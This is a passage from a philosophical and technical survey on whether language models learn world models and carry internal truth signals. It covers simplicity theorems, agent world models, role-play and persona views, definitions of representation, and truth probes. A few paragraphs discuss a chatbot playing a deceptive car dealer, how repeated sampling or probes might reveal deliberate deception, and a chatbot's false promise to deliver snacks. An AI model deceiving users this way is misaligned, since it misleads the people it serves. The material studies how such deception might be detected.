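Even if modelling the world helps prediction, a network might achieve the same score some other way. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues in which a network did both while learning to add on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. It first memorised the training examples, getting all of them right but most new sums wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had switched to a general method that also solved new sums, by placing the numbers on a circle and adding them there.

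Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask when training would favour such a solution. They suppose that hidden variables z produce the observed data x through a function, x = ψ(z). A network has learned the world model if it computes a representation Φ(x) that equals z, apart from a simple change such as reordering the variables.

Many representations fit the data equally well. Suppose a world has two hidden facts. Let z₁ be +1 if it is raining and −1 if it is dry, and let z₂ be +1 on weekdays and −1 at weekends. A network could store z₁ and z₂, or it could store z₁ and the product z₁z₂, which is +1 on wet weekdays and dry weekends. Either pair determines both facts, so no amount of data can show that one is right and the other wrong.

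Zhang and colleagues use simplicity to choose between the two pairs. Any function of variables that take only the values +1 and −1 is a sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. Suppose the network has to predict whether commuter trains are full, which depends only on whether it is a weekday (z₂). With the natural pair, it can use z₂ directly, so the function has degree 1. With the odd pair, it has to multiply the two variables to get z₂, since z₁ × z₁z₂ = z₂, so the degree is 2. If the network had to predict something that depended only on z₁z₂, the odd pair would give the lower degree.

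They derive several theorems from this. For a single task, a network that prefers low degree gains nothing by forming a shared representation first. With many tasks, a shared representation can lower the total degree, and it must do so once the reductions across tasks add up to more than d², where d is the number of hidden variables. If every possible task is equally common, all adequate representations give the same degree on average. But if tasks that are simple in terms of the real variables are even slightly more common, then, as the number of tasks grows without limit, the representation with the lowest total degree is the real variables themselves, up to their order and sign. Predicting text involves an enormous number of different small tasks, and more of them depend on whether it's a weekday than on whether it's a wet weekday or a dry weekend.

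This explains well why training could produce a world model that nobody asked for, but it relies on strong assumptions. The network must fit its data perfectly and find the exact simplest solution, and a few of the tasks must require it to output a hidden variable directly, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that this last condition can often be dropped. The network's design must also suit the tasks. In one of their experiments, standard networks fitted a polynomial within the range of the training data but not outside it. They did much better after the researchers replaced half of the networks' activation functions with simpler ones, such as squaring.

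The theorem assumes that each observation comes from exactly one setting of the hidden variables, and this is the assumption that fits text worst. "Edinburgh is in Wales" might come from a confused tourist, a novelist or somebody writing a trick question, though Edinburgh is in the same place each time. The theorem also does not specify what the hidden variables are. For text, they would include where Edinburgh is, whether the writer knows this, and whether the passage comes from a novel. A network that recovered all of them would have modelled both the world and its writers.

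### Extracting a model from an agent's choices

A different theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns an agent that acts in an environment with finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. Goals can be sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be reasonably competent, meaning that for every such goal its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible.

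From the choices of any such agent, Richens and colleagues show, one can work out how its environment behaves. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an agent with δ = 0 that can handle goals of 51 steps, the estimate of a probability of P = 0.5 is accurate to within 0.1. Accuracy to within 0.01 would require an agent that can handle goals of about 5,000 steps.

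The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot has a lever that sometimes opens a door. With its first move, the robot must commit to the door opening either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome. If we repeat this with other thresholds, we can estimate how often the lever works from the point at which the robot changes its choice, without looking inside the robot or asking it anything.

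Richens and colleagues prove that an environment's transition probabilities cannot be inferred from the behaviour of agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, even if those agents behave perfectly. They also tested their method for recovering a world model from behaviour on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

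The result counts against the old idea that an intelligent machine can do without a model because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues trace this idea to the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They note that the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, but doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan, or what the agent knows. An astronomically large table listing the right action for every goal and situation would also satisfy the theorem, though it would not look like a map. The original proof required the agent to see the whole state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes this requirement, and also shows that agents capable of a narrower range of goals contain enough information to recover a model.

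A language model that only continues text is not an agent in this sense, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. The theorem is more relevant to systems that write and test software over many steps, where the environment is a computer. The "world" in the theorem is whatever environment the agent acts in, and it need not be real. An agent that could achieve goals requiring many steps in a video game set at Hogwarts would have to contain a good model of the game's corridors, but the proof doesn't require it to mark them as fictional. For a chatbot trained to win approval over a long conversation, the environment is mostly the user, so a model of people might be more useful than a model of a place such as Scotland.

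### Predicting who is writing

Andreas (2022) takes the many-writers view in *Language Models as Agent Models*. Individual people with their own goals wrote the documents in the training data, and the model sees nothing of those people except their documents. Andreas argues that a language model is a model of agents in a narrow sense, because in predicting the next word it can infer properties of whoever probably wrote the text so far, including beliefs and intentions, and these inferences then shape what it writes.

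In an idealised form, the calculation is an average over possible writers w:

P(next word | text) = Σ P(w | text) × P(next word | w, text)

Suppose that 95% of writers on British geography are careful and 5% are careless, and that a careful writer has a 0.1% chance of writing "Cardiff is in England", compared with 10% for a careless one. After reading that sentence, a good predictor should put the chance that the writer is careless at 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00095), or about 84%. It should then raise the probability of further mistakes, such as "Wales" after "and Edinburgh is in". A model that always completed the sentence correctly would predict the text people write less accurately.

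This also explains how a model could know a fact and still output a falsehood. The formula weights each account by how likely the writer of the text at hand is to be giving it. Truth matters only through its effect on what people write, but that effect is large. Thousands of writers agree about Edinburgh because they are describing the same real city, whereas their mistakes mostly differ. By the reasoning about simplicity, a network should need less capacity to store one shared account and a list of each group's departures from it than to store every account in full. But the shared account would contain whatever writers tend to agree on, including popular myths and perhaps the fictional claim that Hogwarts is in Scotland.

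### Characters all the way down

Andreas writes about the writers a model infers. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) apply a similar idea to the model's behavior in conversation in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They describe a chatbot as playing a character, and a base model as a simulator that can play any number of characters. The simulator maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and each new sentence narrows the range.

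Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions and then gives up. The chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits, because it had never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot has likewise not settled on a single character, and that a base model has no "true authentic voice" behind the parts it plays. They admit that the twenty-questions problem is easy to fix, since a system could write an object down in hidden notes. Many current chatbots can do this because they reason in text before they answer.

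On this account a chatbot can't literally lie or be sincerely mistaken, but it can play a character who lies or is mistaken. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. When it names France, the 2018 winners, as champions, it is playing a well-informed person from 2018. They propose generating the answer many times to distinguish made-up answers, sincere errors and deliberate deception. An answer the model makes up will vary between attempts, but an error stored in its weights will stay much the same. Deliberate deception may also look stable, but it should vary with the listener. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about the car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knew.

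To deceive each buyer about the right thing, a system playing the dealer has to keep the car's real age and mileage available somewhere, at least while the scene lasts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that role-play rules out a truth signal. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the network explicitly represents its characters. They also restrict their account mostly to base models and say it is unclear whether it holds after reinforcement learning.

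Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to finished chatbots. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a user is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. This would explain some odd falsehoods. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives an example in its short introduction to the work, *The persona selection model*. Claude once promised to bring some employees their snacks in person, dressed in a blazer and tie. Claude could not do this, but a friendly human character might naturally say it.

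In *The persona selection model*, the version posted to a discussion forum, Marks and colleagues add that the simulating network doesn't "puppet" the Assistant for purposes of its own, and that they are unsure how complete their account is. Their theory is compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument about post-training. If developers refine the Assistant partly by rewarding accurate answers, the internal states behind those answers could acquire the function of tracking the world while the system is playing the Assistant. It is unclear whether they would still track the world when the system plays another character.

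Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that language models have beliefs. They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so the agent playing chess today has no interest in yesterday's poem. The second is that a single stable aim, such as pleasing the user, might lie behind all the different performances. The system could then still have a unified model of the world, but it would be harder to find because what the system says would be a poor guide to what it believes.

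### The kinetic energy of a bludger

The researcher David Manheim draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same picture in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*. He grants that a language model contains implicit models of many subjects, comparable to those people use. People also switch between models. For example, someone choosing a restaurant reads reviews rather than simulating the kitchen particle by particle. But he thinks people have a coherent overall model in which they know which part applies when, and that language models lack one. A human world model includes, among other things, the existence of fiction.

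His example is a bludger, an iron ball in the Harry Potter novels that flies around trying to knock players off their broomsticks. A language model can answer a question about a bludger's kinetic energy, and he suspects that a model that does this "probably doesn't have a clear boundary between models of fantasy and models of reality".

A commenter pointed out that the GPT-3.5 answer Manheim had posted did separate fiction from reality. It described how bludgers are depicted "in the Harry Potter universe", with a disclaimer that the model had no specific information about their magical properties. The commenter, a physicist, would have answered in much the same way. Manheim replied that "it's a bunch of fragments". He said he wasn't denying that there are world models inside, only that they form a single coherent one.

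The commenter is right about the example. Kinetic energy is ½mv² for any moving mass, so a 4-kilogram bludger flying at 20 metres per second has 800 joules. Working that out requires only supposing that such a ball exists, just as physics teachers' questions suppose frictionless pulleys. But the phrase "in the Harry Potter universe" is weaker evidence against Manheim's claim than it seems. Fan encyclopedias use it constantly, so a model imitating them would produce it whether or not the label affected anything else. The evidence would be stronger if the model also left bludgers out of a shopping list for a school sports department without being reminded that they are fictional.

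The commenter also doubted that role-play explains everything. Given a prompt of about 2,000 pound signs and a question about how many there were, the model replied that there were ten in the word "Thanksgiving", and it's hard to see which character would give that answer. The commenter blamed invented facts mainly on post-training that rewards an attempt over "I don't know", and perhaps also on generation one token at a time, since a model that has started on a mistake tends to continue it. Manheim agreed about token-by-token generation. A model that has just written a sentence in need of a citation can't delete the sentence, so it supplies a citation. If that is the cause, a hallucination is poor evidence that the model's knowledge is incoherent.

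### Where the predictions differ

To tell the two views apart, we need cases where what people write differs from the facts. Sentences like "Edinburgh is in Scotland" don't help, because nearly all writers agree with the facts there.

Sincerely mistaken characters are one such case. A model might be asked to write as a tourist who believes that Edinburgh is in Wales. If the model keeps one picture of the world and adjusts only its words, a truth signal inside it should still mark the tourist's statement as false. If it has fully adopted the tourist's account, the signal should mark the statement as true. A lying character would be a poor test, because a liar knows the truth and the signal should mark the lie as false on either view. Researchers have tried this kind of experiment, reading truth probes while a model plays a character.

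Most writers are wrong about popular myths in the same way. A model that has learned only what people tend to write should internally group "people use only 10% of their brains" with true statements, at least in contexts where careful writers are rare, but a model that has worked out how brains function should not. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, post-training should move such claims into the group of false statements, but only where the people or programs giving the rewards correctly judge them false.

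The views also differ on how far a change spreads. Suppose a model learns from new documents that a Scottish town has moved its railway station across the river. On the one-world view, the model's walking directions, advice about taxis and answers to exam questions should all change, because they draw on the same map. On Manheim's fragment view, the model could give the new fact when asked about the station but fail to use it when asked for a route. Levinstein's version of the one-world view predicts coherent answers in some subjects and patchy ones in others, so only consistent failure across many subjects would count strongly against it.

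Finally, the two accounts differ on the effect of training on one narrow subject. If developers reward a model for admitting uncertainty about geography, under persona selection we would expect it to become more cautious about medicine too, because the training brings out a more careful character. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument gives no reason to expect that, since the reward would favour only the internal states that helped with geography.

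## What counts as having a model of the world

Whether predicting text well means that a network has a model of the world depends partly on how "world model" is defined. Some researchers require only that one process run in parallel with another. Others require a system that can plan with its model and detect when the model fails. The definitions range roughly from lax to strict, although two of the most common only partly overlap.

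### A machine that works like the tide

In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head, and defined a model as "any physical or chemical system which has a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates. He meant that the model works in the same way as the process in whatever respects matter at the time. His example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of different frequencies into one that rises and falls very nearly as the water does at a given place.

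Craik thought that people predict things in a similar way. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold translates the bridge into words or numbers, reasons from these to other words or numbers, and translates the result back by building to the design. A calculating machine goes through the same steps using the positions of its gears. Testing a model is cheaper than testing the real thing, so shipbuilders used a model in a tank to help design the liner Queen Mary.

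This definition excludes a photograph of the sea, which resembles the tide but doesn't work like it. It also seems to exclude a printed tide table, however accurate, because a table has no working parts. But the definition is still very broad. Craik himself pointed out that the discharge of an electrified cat's fur parallels the emptying of a pool, and we wouldn't say that the cat has a model of the pool. He thought such natural parallels lack only the sense organs and nervous system needed to put them to use. An organism that has these can use its model to "try out various alternatives" before acting. Being able to do this is a much stronger requirement than having a similar structure.

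### A likeness that the system uses

Structural resemblance is easy to find. *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations* (Gładziejewski, 2015) quotes a precise definition. Two systems resemble each other structurally if we can pair some objects in one with objects in the other, and some relations in one with relations in the other, so that whenever a relation holds between objects in one system, its partner holds between their partners. If three mugs differ in height, we can pair the tallest with Inverness, the middle one with Edinburgh and the shortest with Cardiff, and pair "taller than" with "north of". The mugs then structurally resemble the three cities, as would any three things of different sizes.

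Millière and Buckner therefore follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose 2018 theory requires the system to exploit the correspondence, so that its success at some task depends on the match. Gładziejewski illustrates this with an imaginary car that has to drive through an S-shaped track without getting any steering information from the track itself. The car has an S-shaped groove inside it, and as it moves forward, a rudder moves along the groove and turns the steering wheel. The car gets through because the groove has the same shape as the track. If somebody recut the groove into a different shape, the car would hit a wall, whereas rearranging the mugs causes no such failure.

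Millière and Buckner based their minimal definition of a world model on a stricter one in Yildirim and Paul's *From task structures to world models* (2023). Under the stricter definition, a world model represents real-world processes and captures, at an abstract level, how those processes cause things to happen, as a physics engine does for moving objects. Millière and Buckner also allow models of things and their relations, so a street map that a driver follows would meet their definition. It probably wouldn't meet Yildirim and Paul's, because it doesn't simulate anything.

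The same approach applies to a single internal state, such as a pattern of activations that might stand for Edinburgh. According to Millière and Buckner, theories of representation have converged on two conditions. Under the information condition, which probes test, the thing represented must reliably cause the state. Under the use condition, which interventions test, the state must guide the system's behaviour in a way that suits that thing, so that altering the state changes the behaviour intelligibly.

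A state could meet both conditions and still not be a representation, because a representation must be able to be wrong. Most theories allow for error by appealing to what the state has the function of responding to, as with the frog and the bee. For the car, Gładziejewski compares the track it is on with the track on which its groove would have worked. If the two differ, the groove misrepresents the track the car is on.

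Once a theory specifies what counts as an error, researchers can test for one. If a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, for example, they can check whether a probe reads "plural" from the activations. They can then shift the activations towards "singular" and see whether the model writes the correct verb. If both tests succeed, Millière and Buckner would take this as evidence, though not conclusive evidence, that the model had misrepresented the subject rather than represented it correctly and made an error later.

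### Predicting the next state

Researchers in machine learning usually define a world model as something that predicts the results of actions. When an agent in state s takes action a, the model estimates p(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the narrow definition in reinforcement learning as this estimate together with a predictor of rewards. They trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described a control system with an extra module trained to predict future inputs from past inputs and actions. Many researchers now use the term more broadly, for a general-purpose simulator that can also support reasoning about what would have happened if circumstances had been different.

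A world model differs from a policy, which *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines as a mapping from an agent's observations and task to an action. A kitchen robot with only a policy might press the kettle's switch whenever someone asks for tea, without predicting anything. A robot with a world model can predict that pressing the switch would boil the water, and that pressing it while the kettle is empty could damage it.

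Zhu also distinguishes models that take the action as an input from models that predict from observations alone. Suppose the water in a full kettle boils 98% of the time if someone presses the switch, and never if nobody does. A network learns from videos of kitchens in which people press the switch 70% of the time, but it doesn't take the press as an input. Shown a full kettle, it should predict boiling water with a probability of 0.7 × 0.98, or about 69%, because it averages over whether people press the switch. That is a good forecast for kitchens in general, but a robot deciding whether to press the switch needs the separate probabilities of boiling, 98% if it presses and zero if it doesn't.

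An agent rarely sees the whole state of its environment, so its model predicts the next observation from the history of observations and actions, or works with a compressed summary of that history. Zhu points out that the summary need not match the true state piece by piece. MuZero, a game-playing system that Google DeepMind built without giving it the rules, is an extreme example. According to Zidan and colleagues, its model predicts only the quantities that matter for planning.

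This definition admits anything that predicts well enough, whatever goes on inside it. It excludes a floor plan, which shows where the furniture is but contains no actions.

### A definition that looks inside the network

A program could predict every next position in noughts and crosses by looking up the moves so far in a very long table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Their own definition is about what happens between input and output, and it fits in a diagram:

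```
input X ──f₁──▶ activations Z ──f₂──▶ output Y
   ▲                  │                  │
   α                  g                  h
   │                  ▼                  ▼
world W ──φ₁──▶ model state M ──φ₂──▶ behaviour A
```

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world, W, is a real living room. The camera, α, maps the room to pictures, X, and the network computes motor signals, Y, from them. We can split the network's computation at some layer into f₁, which maps the pictures to that layer's activations, Z, and f₂, which maps the activations to the motor signals. The candidate world model, M, is the robot's position on a floor plan.

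Two routes lead from the room to the floor plan. Someone with a tape measure could find that the robot is 2 metres from one wall and 3 metres from another, and write down (2, 3). That is φ₁. Or the camera takes its picture, the front half of the network processes it, and a probe, g, reads a position from the activations. The network contains the model if both routes give the same answer for every state w of the room:

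φ₁(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

As it stands, this is far too easy to satisfy. If g could be any function, it could include a second, more capable network, and we would credit the robot with what that network computed. Li and colleagues therefore require φ₁ and g to be simple in a sense fixed beforehand. A simple g might be a weighted sum or the value of a single neuron. Nobody can write down a living room as a mathematical object, so a simple φ₁ may just be one that a person can easily understand and judge.

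In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was favourable. Here the world W includes the reviewers and their emotions, φ₁ is a person reading a review and judging the writer's mood, and g reads off one neuron. The network therefore contains a model of the writer. By this definition, a system that models only the people who wrote its text has a world model, but not a model of the things they write about.

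Li and colleagues add several conditions to rule out trivial cases. One is that a world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could extract it directly from the input. Gurnee and Tegmark found that simple probes can extract the locations of places from language models' activations, but counts of how often words appear near each other already contain a rough map. Li and colleagues therefore conclude that more work is needed to show that the models learned their maps.

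They take another example from Takens's theorem, a result about systems that change over time. Describing a swinging pendulum takes two numbers, its angle and its speed. A camera might record only how far the pendulum is to the left or right. Under mild conditions, the theorem implies that any five successive readings (2n + 1, where n is 2) contain a smoothly distorted copy of the full state. A network that appears to have learned to represent speed may therefore be doing little more than storing five readings side by side. One check is to replace the front half of the network with a random function and see whether an equally simple probe can still recover the speed.

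A world model can also be trivial because of the output the network is trained to produce. A network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable has to represent favourableness somewhere. Li and colleagues call a model emergent if no simple function could compute it from the output, because then having the model wasn't already part of the task.

A model can meet all these conditions and still have no effect. For example, the floor plan might be in one part of the activations and everything that reaches the motors in another. The right-hand side of the diagram adds a condition that rules this out. For the review network, h is a person judging the mood of the network's text, and A is that mood. The model is causal if the mood varies and M predicts it, so that h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)). Radford and colleagues tested this by fixing the neuron's value while the network wrote. The network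 wrote negative text when the value was zero and positive text when it was one.

The neuron is an incomplete model because it doesn't determine the next character. A complete model would determine the whole output. Li and colleagues think we are unlikely to find one in ChatGPT, though we may find one in networks trained on small artificial tasks such as clock arithmetic. They speculate that the best we can hope for in general-purpose systems is local models, which operate only when the input concerns a particular domain. They also expect their equations to hold only approximately in real networks, which may combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb.

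This is the definition that overlaps with p(s′ | s, a). The lookup table for noughts and crosses predicts the next position perfectly but fails the test for an internal representation. The vacuum cleaner passes if it represents where it is, even if it cannot predict where a left turn would take it, because Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions to later work. Two researchers using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same network has a world model, and both be right.

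### Coherence and trial runs

Millière and Buckner ask whether the parts of a world model also have to fit together. A globally coherent model satisfies the constraints of its domain as a whole, which includes representing different descriptions of the same situation as equivalent. Suppose a system puts Edinburgh's main station ten minutes' walk from the castle when planning the route there, but forty minutes' walk away when planning the return. It then has two conflicting representations of the same street. Researchers have looked for defects of this kind in networks trained on board games and taxi routes.

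This demand for coherence is too strict as a condition for having any world model at all. Most people's mental maps of their own city would fail it in places, and Craik expected every working model to break down somewhere because a model is not the thing it imitates. Coherence also doesn't distinguish models of the real world from models of fictional ones, since a carefully edited fantasy novel can be more consistent than a hastily written guidebook. Coherence works better as a measure of how good a world model is.

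Offline use is a more promising requirement. Gładziejewski argues that a representation must be able to do its job without contact with the thing it represents. He applies this to an example from Tonneau, a key and its lock. The key works only because its shape matches the lock, so it seems to exploit a likeness just as the grooved car does, but it has to touch the lock to work, and we wouldn't say that it represents the lock. The grooved car meets the requirement in a weak sense, because neither the groove nor the steering wheel touches the track, although the car as a whole is on it.

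For the strong sense, he imagines a car that also contains a miniature car and a set of miniature tracks. Before setting off, the full-size car tries several grooves in miniature and picks the one that works. This is the trying out of alternatives that Craik described, and many cognitive scientists also expect it of a world model. They think a world model should let a system simulate possible futures, infer hidden causes and work out what would have happened if things had been different. This requirement excludes a system that has an accurate map but only reacts to its current position on it.

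A system that estimates p(s′ | s, a) can plan by using each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction, but errors accumulate. If each step is right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent and never cancel out, a chain of ten steps is right only about 60% of the time. A chatbot that writes out the likely results of several repairs before recommending one seems to plan in a similar way, using words. However, Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of such reasoning can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

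Planning of this kind requires the system to keep the trial separate from the real event. A crash in the miniature must not make the real car brake. This separation is a rudimentary form of reality status, but a designer could achieve it by building the miniature as a separate part, without any internal mark for "real" or "supposed".

### Errors that the system can find for itself

When the grooved car hits a wall, its owner can see that the groove had the wrong shape, but nothing in the car detects the error. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, argues that a state represents something for a system only if the system itself can detect when the state is wrong. He thinks the usual theories cannot meet this condition. If a frog takes a pebble for a fly, this is an error under a theory based on function because evolution selected the frog's internal state for responding to flies. But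 a frog cannot compare its present state with its evolutionary history, so the error exists only for an outside observer.

He also objects to another theory, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor. On that theory, when a horse on a dark night triggers someone's idea of a cow, this is an error because horses would not trigger the idea unless cows did, while cows would trigger it even if horses never did. But a poison molecule that mimics one of the body's transmitter molecules can dock on a cell and set off the same response. The poison would not have this effect unless the transmitter did, while the transmitter would have it even if the poison never did. The cell malfunctions when the poison docks, but it wasn't representing anything.

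Bickhard's alternative starts from action. When a frog sees a fly, part of its nervous system indicates that it can flick its tongue and that doing so will lead to some internal state, such as the one that follows swallowing. This indication presupposes a suitable environment but doesn't describe it. If the frog flicks its tongue at a pebble, the expected state doesn't occur. Because this failure happens inside the frog, it can affect what the frog does next, and the frog doesn't need to view itself from outside to detect the error. Bickhard also thinks that a system that can't detect its own errors cannot really learn, and can only develop what its design already contained.

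A robot that predicts boiling water, presses the switch and then observes cold water can detect an error in this way, if it keeps comparing its predictions with what happens. Pretraining a language model is a more doubtful case, because the penalty at each token measures how far the model's prediction is from a text that may itself be wrong. After training, the model normally answers users without this penalty being computed. A chatbot that runs a program and receives an error message is more like the frog with the pebble.

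Philosophers disagree about whether representation requires error detection. Gładziejewski lists it last among his four conditions, after resemblance, guidance of action and offline use. He holds that the four together are enough for representation, but doesn't claim that each is necessary. *Error detection is not necessary for representation* calls the condition unmotivated and too strong, because it would rule out representations proposed to explain visual illusions. In one illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them, so the visual system seems to represent a false length without detecting the mistake. Bickhard requires only that errors be potentially detectable, and could answer that the person who measured the lines has detected this one. The dispute then depends on whether the visual system or the whole person has to detect the error.

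*Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms* defends a more modest kind of error detection, in which a mechanism checks whether its representations cohere with one another. Such a mechanism is easier to build than one that compares representations with the world, but it misses more errors, because representations that share a mistake can still cohere.

### Whether a believer needs the concept of truth

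A system can register that an action has failed without having any idea of being wrong. Davidson argues in *Rational Animals* that anything with beliefs must have this idea. Suppose someone believes there is a coin in their pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. They might just stop believing the coin is there. To be surprised in Davidson's sense, and not only startled, they must notice a contrast between what they believed and what they now believe. That involves believing that their earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief.

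He holds that nobody could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises like this. A believer therefore needs the concept of belief. Since a belief is right or wrong depending on how things are, a believer also needs the concept of objective truth.

His other claim is that this concept requires language. A person bolted to the ground can see the direction of a distant object but often cannot tell how far away it is. Working out the distance takes a bearing from a second place, which requires being able to move. Davidson thought that two speakers talking about the same object provide something like two bearings, and so give each other the idea of how the object is independently of either of them. He had no proof that this was the only way to get the idea, and wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this".

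Davidson allowed that a creature without language might tell shapes and colours apart, learn from experience and extend what it has learned to new cases. He denied that any of this shows a grasp of the difference between what it believes and what is true. The weakest step in his argument is the claim that having beliefs requires being capable of reflective surprise, which involves recognising that an earlier belief was false. A dog that digs for a bone, finds nothing and starts digging somewhere else has changed its mind in some sense, but it isn't obvious that it must also think its earlier belief was false.

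The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that Davidson and several others were "hyper-intellectualizing" what it takes to represent the world. A review of his 2010 book *Origins of Objectivity* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* explains his alternative. The light reaching an eye is compatible with many scenes, such as a small plate nearby or a large one far away. Automatic processes in the visual system settle on one, so an animal can see the plate as round from the side and as the same size when it is further off. Burge calls such abilities perceptual constancies and regards them as enough for perceiving objects accurately or inaccurately.

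On this account, the animal doesn't need to represent the principles its visual system follows, any more than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness* quotes Burge, who rejects the view that the conditions that make objective representation possible "must be represented by the individual".

Davidson's conclusion is about belief and Burge's is about perception, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. A dog could represent the plate even if Davidson is right that it has no beliefs. Burge's claim is more relevant to world models. It also has better support, because it draws on a large body of work in the science of vision, while Davidson's argument has a gap that he acknowledged. If Burge is right, a creature can represent the world, correctly or incorrectly, without any concept of error.

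Burge's account also challenges theories that explain error by function. He argues that false alarms about predators may make an animal fitter, for instance by keeping it strong and agile, but each is still an error. The same objection bears on Coelho Mollo and Millière's proposal that post-training can give a network's internal states the function of tracking facts. Post-training rewards the network's answers, and a state that misrepresents the facts can still contribute to a rewarded answer.

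A researcher could look for something like a constancy in a language model by checking whether the same internal state appears when a text mentions "Edinburgh", "the Scottish capital" or the nickname "Auld Reekie". This would only be an analogy, because Burge is concerned with the perception of physical objects, and the review argues that even for these his account relies too heavily on vision.

### Four systems compared

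Because a truth signal and a world model are different things, a system may have either one, both or neither:

| | Has a truth signal | Has no truth signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a world model** | A scientist predicts rain from a falling barometer, sees a dry day, and looks for the fault in the instrument or the theory. | A weather simulator steps today's pressure and wind forward hour by hour. If someone enters an invented heatwave, it runs in exactly the same way. |
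| **Has no world model** | A store of true sentences, kept apart from false ones, includes "Inverness is north of Edinburgh" and "Edinburgh is north of Cardiff". Asked about Inverness and Cardiff, it returns nothing. | A program prints words at random. Very rarely it prints "Edinburgh is in Scotland", and nothing inside it is different when it does. |

The store has a truth signal only because somebody else checked and sorted the sentences. It has no concept of truth; in this table, only the scientist does. Adding more sentences, even one with the answer about Inverness and Cardiff, would make the store a longer lookup table, not a world model in the sense of Li and colleagues.

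The simulator does well on most of the criteria. It works like the atmosphere in the respects that matter, its forecasts succeed only if its structure matches the atmosphere's, and it computes only possible futures. But nothing in it distinguishes a real day from an invented one. Forecasting centres compensate by regularly comparing the simulated weather with new measurements and correcting it. The combined system can detect its own errors, as Bickhard requires, but it still has no concept of error.

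Criteria based on likeness involve truth, but someone outside the system does the checking. In the diagram of the vacuum cleaner, the equation holds only if the robot represents its position accurately, but the person with the tape measure compares the represented position with the actual one, and the robot never computes φ₁. An estimate of p(s′ | s, a) must also match what really happens, and a researcher can confirm this with test data even if the model contains no check of its own. Coherence requires a system's states to agree with one another, which they could do in a consistent fiction, and planning requires only that trial runs stay separate from real ones.

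Bickhard's condition is the weakest of those that require the system itself to contain a check, which can be as basic as an expected act of swallowing that doesn't happen. Davidson's requirement of a concept of objective truth and Smith's requirement of deference to reality are much stronger, and they were proposed as conditions for belief and judgment, not for having a model. Sceptics who argue that a system with no notion of truth can have no world model must therefore include one of these requirements in their definition of "world model". They would then have to accept that a weather simulator, run on its own, is not a model of the weather.

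## Whether language models carry an internal signal of truth

Finding a world model in a language model would not show that the model also has a truth signal. Researchers have looked for a truth signal directly, by reading a model's activations while it processes sentences. They soon found patterns that distinguish true statements from false ones, and have since argued mostly about what else those patterns might reflect.

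### Searching without labels

The obvious way to train a truth probe is to give it sentences that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to avoid this because people can't always judge whether a statement is true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, instead relies on the fact that exactly one of a clear statement and its negation is true.

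They take a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both versions through the model and record the activations. A probe could easily latch on to the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, so the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". The probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make this penalty as small as possible:

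penalty = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

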